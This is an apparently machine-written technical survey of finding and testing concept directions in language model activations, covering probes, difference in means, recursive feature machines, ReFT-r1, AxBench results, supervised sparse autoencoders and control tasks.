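# Supervising concept directions in language model activations to track named features

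## Activations, directions and what it means to track a named feature

For each piece of text it reads, a language model produces a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers at every layer. Researchers call this vector an activation or hidden state. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in advance, but some directions in the space of activations seem to correspond to properties that people can describe in words, such as that the text is about law, that the sentence is in French, or that the writer is angry. A named feature is a property of this kind that a person or another model can label as present or absent. A concept direction is a vector meant to correspond to one named feature.

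If a direction reliably tracked its feature, a developer could use it to monitor a model, for example by watching the model's score on a deception direction. Adding the direction to the activations could steer the output towards the feature, and deleting it might remove a concept that the model should not use. Labels are the obvious way to find such directions, but it is hard to know whether a direction found this way tracks the feature it is named after.

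### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at the word "court" can differ between an article on tennis and one on a lawsuit. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

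h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the stream itself does no processing and layers pass information to one another by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for each vocabulary item, which gives each possible next token a score.

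An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have therefore written to the stream for every dimension it has.

### Scoring an activation against a direction

The basic tool for reading an activation is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Suppose a model's activations had only three dimensions and represented two features. The model adds a = (1, 0, 1) for a text about law and f = (0, 1, 1) for each unit of formality. A court ruling with formality 2 then has the activation (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3).

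The vector b = (½, −½, ½) can score texts for law without counting formality, because its dot product with a is 1 and with f is 0. If we used a itself, formality would affect the score, because a and f overlap in the third entry. For the ruling, the dot product with a is 1×1 + 2×0 + 3×1 = 4.

| Text | About law? | Activation | Score with a | Score with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message about a lawsuit | yes | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
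| Court ruling | yes | (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Invitation to a state banquet | no | (0, 3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Text message about lunch | no | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually summarise such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table contains four pairs of one legal and one non-legal text. Vector a scores the legal text higher in three of them, for an AUROC of 0.75, and b does so in all four, for an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of negatives. Without the banquet invitation, a would also get 1. The AUROC also reflects only the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUROC may still lack a sensible threshold for raising an alarm.

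The gap between a and b can also arise outside this example. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model uses to write the feature, from its probe vector, which is used to read it. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular while the readout still works. For the readout to work, the probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. A feature's two vectors converge if both must have length one and the permitted error shrinks to zero.

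This matters when turning a detector into a steering vector. In the example, adding a to an activation raises the law score by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. Adding b raises the law score by only 0.75 and also lowers formality by 0.25, as measured by the matching readout (−½, ½, ½). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, attribute this to a and b being different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Stretching the first axis by a factor of two doubles the first entry of a, but the first entry of b must halve to keep the score the same. Converting one vector into the other requires an assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one proposal, a "causal inner product" that connects probing with steering.

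### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

The example takes for granted what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it roughly as follows. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ with which its feature is present:

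h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A model may need a lot of nonlinear computation to determine whether a text is about law, but only the step from the feature's strength to the activation has to be linear.

In a classic example of linear representation, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, together favour linear representations. They show this in a simplified model of language and confirm some of that model's predictions on LLaMA-2.

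The hypothesis has exceptions. Days of the week and months can form circles, which take up two dimensions, and Yao and colleagues cite them as a case where no single direction is enough. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that directions will behave linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that layers add their outputs to the stream, but each output is a nonlinear function of the layer's input. A vector added at layer 10 may therefore not produce a proportional change at layer 20. Adding vectors often seems to work anyway, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

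A larger complication is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three dimensions have room for three mutually perpendicular directions, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. The result is interference. If v is the readout vector for feature i, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split its score into three parts:

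v·h = (v·wᵢ)xᵢ + sum over other features j of (v·wⱼ)xⱼ + v·ξ

The first part is signal and the second is cross-talk from other features. In the last part, ξ is whatever in the activation the listed features do not account for.

Networks can tolerate cross-talk when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given text. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks also stored the others, in overlapping directions. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are present at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read each one with a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

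Because of superposition, a low score from a linear detector is also weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-off features in a single dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. A nonlinear decoder reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. It errs only when both are present, so it is almost always right if the features are rare. The best linear readout explains just half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

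### Why a feature has no reserved place

Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the actual next token. It doesn't specify where in the activation the model should represent a concept such as law, or whether it should represent it at all. One could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so in theory no coordinate is special. In practice some coordinates do stand out, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common optimizer that rescales its updates separately for each dimension. This rescaling does not give any coordinate a meaning that people could know in advance.

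Training on text alone does put pressure on at least some concepts. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech and type of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each checkpoint they found the directions that let a linear classifier read the concept, then measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to them. From training step 64 onwards, that sensitivity exceeded the level for a control task with random labels in 90% of measurements on Pythia-1B and 87% on Pythia-410M. But the researchers had to find the directions again at every checkpoint, because nothing had fixed them in place.

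One response is to look for directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into coefficients z₁, z₂, …, and its decoder rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the dictionary directions. A typical training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. People name each direction after training by looking at the texts that activate it, whereas supervision with labels starts from the name. Because an SAE learns its directions before anyone names them, nothing guarantees that "about law" will get a direction of its own, or only one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence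 that SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features.

### What "tracking" means

To say that a direction tracks its named feature is to make three separate claims.

The direction detects the feature, meaning that its score is high on texts that have the feature and low on texts that do not, including texts unlike those used to find the direction. The usual evidence is AUROC on held-out text.

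The model uses the direction as the named feature, meaning that changing the activation along the direction changes the output in the way the name predicts. For example, pushing the activation along a "law" direction should make the output more like legal text.

A direction that tracks legal content should carry little else. Its score should not change with formality or the writer's gender when the legal content is held fixed, and moving activations along the direction should not change those properties.

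A detector can identify a feature with perfect accuracy even if the model ignores that feature, as Madsen and colleagues stress. They cite earlier studies in which classifiers recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized embeddings. Shi and colleagues apply the same caution in their six-level scale of claims about features, which places reading a value from an activation near the bottom and changing behaviour through the feature near the top. Even if changing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction's name can still be misleading. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable called "sports" also encodes gender. An analyst could correctly predict how changing the variable affects the output and still be wrong about what the variable means.

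How much each claim matters depends on the purpose. A monitor needs only detection that works on new text. Steering also requires that the model use the direction, and any extra content in the direction causes side effects. Removing a concept requires that the model not keep another copy of the feature elsewhere, which none of the three claims covers.

### What the labels can train

Labels usually enter training through an auxiliary loss, an extra term added to the main objective and computed here from activations and concept labels. The general form is

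L = L_task + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

where L_task is the ordinary prediction loss and each weight λ sets how much its term counts. A simple auxiliary term takes the score w·h for a direction w, converts it into a probability that the feature is present, and penalises the model when that probability disagrees with the label. Raising λ enforces the label more strictly, possibly at some cost to prediction. The effect of such a term depends on which numbers it is allowed to change.

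If the model stays frozen, training changes only the direction w. There is no task loss to balance, and the labels train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the feature from the activations. This takes little compute and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. It can find a direction that already exists, but it does not train the model to use that direction.

The same loss term can instead adjust the model's own weights, so that training changes the activations. The developer can then choose a direction w in advance and train the model to write the feature along it. Detection along w should be good, because the loss directly rewards it. However, the model could satisfy the loss by writing the correct label along w while basing its predictions on information stored elsewhere.

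A concept layer addresses that problem in the architecture by making predictions pass through a set of labelled values. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish such designs from tools applied afterwards by whether the interpretable component lies on the path of computation, so that changing it directly alters the output. But no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to predict the next word. Many designs therefore also include a remainder for what the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, write the score of each possible output token as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. If the remainder accounts for most of the prediction, the sum is still exact, but the named concepts explain very little of what the model does.

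## Fitting directions to labels in a frozen model

The simplest way to get a concept direction is to leave the model unchanged and fit a vector to labelled activations. A researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 if it has the feature and 0 if not, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. Some methods save only the activation at the last token, which can contain information from the whole text through attention. Others use every token and give each one the label of its text, even though, if the feature is law, most words in a court ruling are not about law by themselves.

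### Difference in means and the logistic probe

Difference in means requires no training. The researcher averages the activations of the texts with the feature, averages those of the texts without it, and subtracts:

d = (mean of h over texts with the feature) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Properties that vary independently of the label tend to cancel out, but if the legal texts in the sample are also more formal on average, d will include formality.

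A logistic probe instead learns a direction w and an offset b by correcting its own mistakes. It converts the score of each activation into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss for one text is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when p is close to the label y. Each training step changes w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. A legal text with too low a score therefore pulls w towards its activation, and a non-legal text with too high a score pushes w away. Texts that the probe already classifies with confidence hardly count, whereas difference in means gives every text in a class the same weight.

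With 200 labelled texts and thousands of dimensions, some direction w will separate the texts perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalise long vectors w, test on held-out texts, and sometimes compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on control tasks, which use random labels.

In 2018, Kim and colleagues called the vector w of such a classifier a "concept activation vector". Working with image-classification networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate, say, images of stripes from random images, then measured whether a small step along w raised the network's score for "zebra". This method assumes that the direction that best detects stripes is also the direction along which the network represents more stripes.

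### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

That assumption can fail even when the labels are perfect. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use a model from earlier work on vision networks to explain why. In its simplest form, an activation is

h = αs + βn

where s is the direction along which the network writes the feature, α is the feature's strength, and n is a distractor whose strength β has nothing to do with the feature. As with law and formality in the earlier example, the best vector w for reading α has to avoid the distractor, so it may point in a different direction from s.

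A two-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that activations average (0, 0) for texts without a feature and (2, 0) for texts with it, so the model represents the feature along the first axis. Both coordinates also contain Gaussian noise with variance 1 and covariance 0.8, perhaps because text length shifts both in the same direction.

Reading only the first number, with s = (1, 0), gives two groups of scores whose averages are 2 apart and whose standard deviation is 1. The AUROC is 0.92. The second number says nothing about the feature by itself, but it reveals much of the noise in the first. If the second number is 1, the noise in the first is 0.8 on average. The vector w = (1, −0.8) subtracts this estimate. The averages of the two groups remain 2 apart, while the variance of the score falls to

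1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

and its standard deviation to 0.6. The AUROC rises to 0.99, which is the best any direction can do here. With enough data, a logistic probe would find this direction. In general it is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class averages and Σ is the covariance of the noise.

| Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | AUROC | Result of moving (0, 0) until its score rises by 2 |
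|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = (1, 0), from difference in means | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | (2, 0) |
| w = (1, −0.8), from a logistic probe | 2 | 0.6 | 0.99 | (1.22, −0.98) |

The two directions are about 39 degrees apart. Moving along s turns an average text without the feature into an average text with it. Moving along w until the probe's score rises by the same amount adds only 61% of the feature. It also lowers the second number by almost a standard deviation, although the two numbers normally rise and fall together. The later layers then receive an activation unlike those real texts produce.

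Once a researcher has w, the labelled texts are not needed to recover s. Doumanoglou and colleagues cite a formula that uses the probe's score z = w·h:

estimate of s = cov(h, z) / var(z)

If half the texts in the example have the feature, z has a covariance of 1.36 with the first number and 0 with the second, and its variance is 1.36, so the estimate is (1, 0), the correct writing direction. RCAV, a method for testing how a concept affects a network's predictions, originally moved activations along the detector's direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues follow a later recommendation to use the writing direction instead.

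### Recursive feature machines

Moving a given distance along w always changes a linear probe's score by the same amount. Recursive feature machines (RFMs) avoid this restriction by fitting a nonlinear function to the labels, then finding the directions to which that function is most sensitive. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applies RFMs to language models.

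1. Fit a predictor f that compares a new activation with every labelled one. Its prediction is f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + α₂K(h, h₂) + …, where the weights α come from regression on the labels. The similarity K shrinks exponentially with the distance between two activations.
2. At each labelled activation hᵢ, compute the gradient gᵢ, which is the direction in which f rises fastest. Average the products gᵢgᵢᵀ into a square matrix M, the average gradient outer product.
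3. Redefine the distance between two activations as √((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)). Differences along directions that affected the prediction now count for more. Fit f again with the new distance, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
4. Take the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which f changes most on average (in squared terms), as the concept direction.

If f were linear, every gradient would equal w, and the procedure would return the direction of an ordinary linear probe. RFM directions are therefore primarily detectors, and the fit does not measure how the model responds to them. M can also give several directions when a concept depends on more than one.

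Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM with linear and logistic regression on hallucination detection, using activations from the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On a question-answering dataset, all three reached between 91.6% and 92.8% accuracy, with logistic regression slightly ahead. When they transferred the directions from question answering to hallucinations in general, accuracy was 82.0% for RFM, 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. RFM also led on two smaller datasets, but by margins about as large as the variation between random splits of the data.

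Combining layers closed most of the gap between RFM and logistic regression. Beaglehole and colleagues projected the activation at each layer onto that layer's directions and trained a final predictor on all the projections. On the transfer task, logistic regression then reached 81.8% and RFM 83.7%. The evidence for RFM over simpler probes is thus strongest for detectors that use a single layer and are applied to text unlike their training data.

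### ReFT-r1, one direction for both jobs

None of these methods observes what happens when the direction changes the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* (2025) introduced together with a benchmark of the same name, adds this to the training. It belongs to a family called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which keeps a model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector w and uses it in two ways:

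1. At each token i, it computes a detection score aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ).
2. It averages the k highest scores in the text and calls the result ā.
3. It replaces each activation hᵢ with hᵢ + āw, and lets the model continue from there.
4. It adjusts w so that the edited model gives higher probability to responses that contain the concept.

The training loss is

L = next-token loss of the edited model + λ × (sum of aᵢ over tokens outside the top k)

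The penalty discourages high scores on most tokens, so a high score can indicate the concept. The next-token loss depends on w through the model's later layers, so minimizing it trains w to have the right effect on the output. Distributed alignment search also trains directions through their effects, but it does so by swapping activations between inputs.

### What AxBench measured

AxBench covers 500 concepts in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, open models from Google, at two layers of each. The concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contain it and 72 that do not, and each supervised method learned from these 144 examples.

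The detection score is the AUROC on new texts. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, one for containing the concept, one for following the instruction, and one for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with a zero on any of them scores zero overall.

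The scores below are averages over the four combinations of model and layer. LoRA, the fine-tuning method in the table, trains a small addition to a model's weight matrices.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
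| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

A direction's AUROC for detecting a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. The three supervised directions detect the concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores differ by more than a factor of five. The probe steers worse than difference in means, as expected from the two-dimensional example. ReFT-r1, the only one trained on the effect of its edits, steers best. Using labels to choose an SAE feature greatly improves detection but barely changes steering.

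The detection scores call for some caution because a classifier that only counts words, with no access to activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to detect from the vocabulary of the synthetic texts, and a direction could score well by responding to a handful of words.

Later work has mostly changed the results for steering through activations, which *AxBench* concluded was "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, replaced the next-token loss with a preference objective that trains steering and suppression together. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models from 2B to 27B. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) used edits that imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. These edits beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, but on the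 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Choosing features differently has also improved steering with SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens associated with a feature match its activity, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on the generated text. Features with high output scores steered far better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept. This probably explains why choosing SAE features by their detection AUROC improved steering so little in AxBench.

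*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines when each feature has its own steering strength, chosen from 20 values. The comparison may favour steering somewhat, because the search picks the strength with the best rating and prompting has no comparable setting to tune.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested two trained adapters on all 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B. LoRA scored 0.914 for steering, and a shift adapter scored 0.867. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because the test used different instructions and judged answers of 64 tokens instead of 128. They still suggest that LoRA's low score in the original benchmark depended partly on the set-up.

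### Do directions that steer well also detect?

AxBench measured how well detectors steer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested the reverse on 11 tasks, including steering a model to write C++ instead of Python, make text more positive, and reason step by step. Their four models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B.

They fitted RFM directions to labelled prompts, 200 of them for most tasks. They also trained LoRA and a version of ReFT on 10 example completions per task, restricting both to a single direction at each layer. To test a direction as a monitor, they projected each prompt's last-token activation onto it and trained a linear classifier on the resulting number to detect whether the prompt contained the concept. They then tested the classifier on new prompts, where guessing would be right about 50% of the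 time. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Direction | Accuracy averaged over all layers | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| LoRA | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random | 66–68% | 85–96% |

RFM directions were the best monitors on every model, while the LoRA and ReFT directions did only slightly better than random ones. Training a direction to change behaviour evidently does not also make it a good detector. However, the comparison is uneven because only the RFM directions had been fitted to the concept labels used in the test. It is also weak evidence about ReFT-r1, which detected well in AxBench and has a detection score in its training, unlike the ReFT variant tested here. Hsu and colleagues did not test difference in means or logistic probes as monitors, so the result does not show that RFM is the best way to fit a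 direction to labels.

At the best layer, the random directions classified at least 85% of prompts correctly on average. The two groups of prompts must differ so much in some layers that nearly any direction captures part of the difference. A monitoring accuracy of 90% on tasks like these is therefore weak evidence that a direction is specifically related to the concept.

Steering results from the same work point in a similar direction. The usual method adds a vector d with the same strength everywhere. Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS) lets the strength depend on the activation:

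h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Here d stays fixed, and training on the 10 completions adjusts only c and c₀ at each layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average success rate with RFM directions from 65% at a fixed strength to 87%. With random directions in place of d, CLAS still reached 72%. Steering can evidently succeed largely because of the learned c, so success with CLAS does not by itself show that d represents the concept.

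At a fixed strength, steering with random directions succeeded about a third of the time on the same model, and the supervised directions differed little from one another. Difference in means succeeded on 69% of prompts, logistic probes on 66% and RFM on 65%, and the order changed from model to model. AxBench had found a much larger gap between probes and difference in means. Hsu and colleagues steered at every layer and scored whether the task succeeded, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

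### Sparse autoencoders with labelled slots

The methods described so far fit one concept at a time and ignore the rest of the activation. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, but people have to name its features afterwards. Several groups have combined the two approaches by reserving some SAE coefficients, or slots, for labelled concepts. Each slot has an encoder vector that reads the concept from the activation and a decoder vector that writes it back, so reading and writing no longer have to use the same direction.

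Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserve a single slot. Their SAE reads the output of the MLP in one block of Llama-3-8B and expands it into 24,576 coefficients, of which it keeps the 2,048 largest. If z₀ is the value of the reserved slot before this selection and y is the label, the loss is

L = reconstruction error + cross-entropy(σ(z₀), y)

The cross-entropy term is the loss of a logistic probe, with the encoder's first row as the probe's direction. Each token gets the label of its whole prompt, on the assumption that words unrelated to the concept will average out. When the model runs, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP output. Multiplying z₀ by a chosen factor then steers the text.

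Härle and colleagues trained separate versions of SCAR for toxicity, safety and Shakespearean style. Each slot's value rose with the strength of its concept in the text, and the toxicity slot also worked on a second dataset not used in training. To measure how concentrated the information was, they built decision trees from SAE coefficients and counted the nodes needed for an F1 score of 0.9. Trees built from SCAR needed up to 98% fewer nodes than those built from an ordinary SAE. They tested steering only for toxicity. Steering reduced the toxicity of continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, with little change on standard benchmarks.

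The loss in SCAR rewards the slot for containing toxicity. It does not penalise the other 24,575 coefficients for containing it as well. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, add a term for this, along with slots for several concepts at once. They train in two stages. During the first, the SAE learns without labels to reconstruct activations. The second stage continues with three supervised terms:

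L = L_SAE + λ₁L_align + λ₂L_⊥ + λ₃L_val

L_SAE contains the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. L_align is a cross-entropy loss that makes the correct slot the most active. L_⊥ penalises correlations between the labelled slots and the unlabelled coefficients, which makes the SAE less likely to store a second copy of the concept elsewhere. For L_val, a small network predicts the first token of the answer from the value of the correct slot.

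L_val has a drawback if a slot is meant to contain only the feature it is named after. A slot called "university" should signal that the question is about a university, but L_val also rewards it for carrying information about which university.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of these people and questions about them, froze it, and trained SAEs on its activations, assigning one slot to each of the six attributes. At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active on every test question with familiar wording and on 91% of those with new wording.

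The researchers also ran a swap test to see whether the slots could control GPT-2's answer. For example, they asked for someone's birth date but added the decoder direction of the "university" slot to the activation. They counted the swap as a success only if the model then named that person's university. Their abstract reports success in 94.8% of swaps, while their detailed results for layer 6 give 84.7%. The success rate was 54% when the direction was added at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. In about three quarters of the failures at strength 2, the answer was wrong but still of the right type, such as a different university.

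Removing parts of the loss gave a more informative result than the headline figure:

| Training | Correct slot most active, new wording | Successful swaps at best strength |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without L_align | 17% (chance) | 5% |
| Without L_⊥ | 69% | 5% |
| Without L_val | 17% | 72% |

Without L_⊥, the slots still identified most questions but had almost no control over the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concept information leaking into the unlabelled coefficients. Without L_val, the slots were useless for detection, but a very strong push along their decoder directions still changed most answers.

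The first, unlabelled stage mattered less for matching slots to concepts. Without it, accuracy on held-out questions was about the same, but reconstruction was worse and the unlabelled coefficients became highly redundant.

Two-hop questions were much harder to control. These combined two of 20 possible relations, asking, for instance, for the friend of someone's mentor. GPT-2 had to name the intermediate person first and then the final one. The correct slot was the most active at both steps in every case, but swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time, compared with up to about 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. A linear probe that identified relations with nearly 100% accuracy also gave less control than the labelled slots. Yang and colleagues argue that swaps usually failed because the final answer depends on information that attention gathers from many positions, while the swap changed one position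 in one layer.

These experiments support the fairly narrow claim that supervision can give each concept its own slot when the concepts are few, exactly labelled and mutually exclusive, and that the slot can control the answer in simple factual recall. L_align as written assumes exactly one correct concept per example, but real text can express several at once, such as a ruling that is legal, formal and angry. The questions also followed templates that nearly name the attribute. Yang and colleagues left out more indirect questions written by a language model because GPT-2 often could not answer them.

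A larger test used 91 relations from Freebase, a database of general facts. The most active slot was correct for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with new wording or people. Both figures are far above chance, but the test did not include swaps. Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from the supervised training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises them.

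Other designs use the labels even more directly. Härle and colleagues followed SCAR with G-SAE, which ties SAE coefficients to labelled concepts and measures how exclusively each coefficient represents its concept. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, give each concept a block of 10 coefficients. A block is zero when its concept is labelled absent, and takes the same learned values in every example where the concept is present. A decoder learns to rebuild the activation from these blocks.

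They applied this to the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They inspected more than 50 images in which the block for brown hair had been replaced with the one for blond hair, and all had the right hair colour, including those with combinations absent from the training data. The edits sometimes also changed other parts of the image. The basic version has no encoder, so it cannot detect concepts in an unlabelled prompt.

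### What freezing the model rules out

All of these methods work with whatever activations the model already computes. A probe for law can avoid picking up formality, but the two directions still overlap inside the model. If no linear readout recovers a feature well, more labels cannot make a single direction a good detector of it.

Steering changes activations only while the vector is being added. SCAR intervenes more deeply, because later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original MLP output, but the model's own weights still determine the activations that the SAE reconstructs. In the AlignSAE experiments, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2's weights before they added the slots, using no loss that referred to the slots. Making a model store a named feature in a chosen place requires using the concept labels to train the weights that produce the activations.

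## Testing whether a direction tracks its feature

A direction can detect a concept almost perfectly but barely steer the model, as in AxBench, so no single score is enough to show that it tracks a feature. The tests that take the least compute only read activations, while others change the activations and observe how the model behaves. All of these tests apply equally to directions fitted to a frozen model and directions built into the model by training.

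### Detection on new text

The usual test is to measure the direction's AUROC on held-out texts. An AUROC near 0.5 is evidence that the direction doesn't track the feature, and a high one shows that it does more than fit quirks of individual training texts. However, held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and share the same accidental correlations. If all the legal texts are court rulings and all the others are chat messages, a direction that tracks formality will pass the test for legal text.

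Researchers can test whether a direction relies on a correlated property by measuring its AUROC on shifted data. They can collect texts from another source or deliberately break a suspected correlation. For example, if legal content and formality are correlated, they can add casual chat messages about lawsuits and formal banquet invitations. A large fall in AUROC suggests that the direction relied on the correlated property. Passing the test rules out reliance only on the properties they varied.

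It also helps to compare a probe with detectors that don't use the activations. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The probe reached 93% accuracy. A baseline that used only the last token before the verb reached 85%, and always guessing the more common answer gave 67%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labels, so its accuracy partly reflects its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task that has meaningless labels. Their real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "court"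 might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

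*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions what control tasks measure, because they don't look much like language. A control task gives a word such as "love" a single tag, although real text uses it as both a noun and a verb. The best way to solve such a task is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is most reliable for comparing probes on the same activations.

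A control task also has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from hidden states. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well by identifying a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with AUROCs higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

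Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels cannot show that it has learned the wrong feature. If the legal texts in the data also tend to be formal, a probe meant to detect law that has learned formality instead will still have high selectivity, because formality predicts the law labels much better than the random ones.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (x, y), and the later layers use only x. A probe can recover y perfectly, but changing y has no effect on the output. Probe training fits the probe's weights to the labels, but next-token training has already fixed the weights of the later layers. A feature can remain readable because earlier layers used it, or because it is a by-product of something else the model computes.

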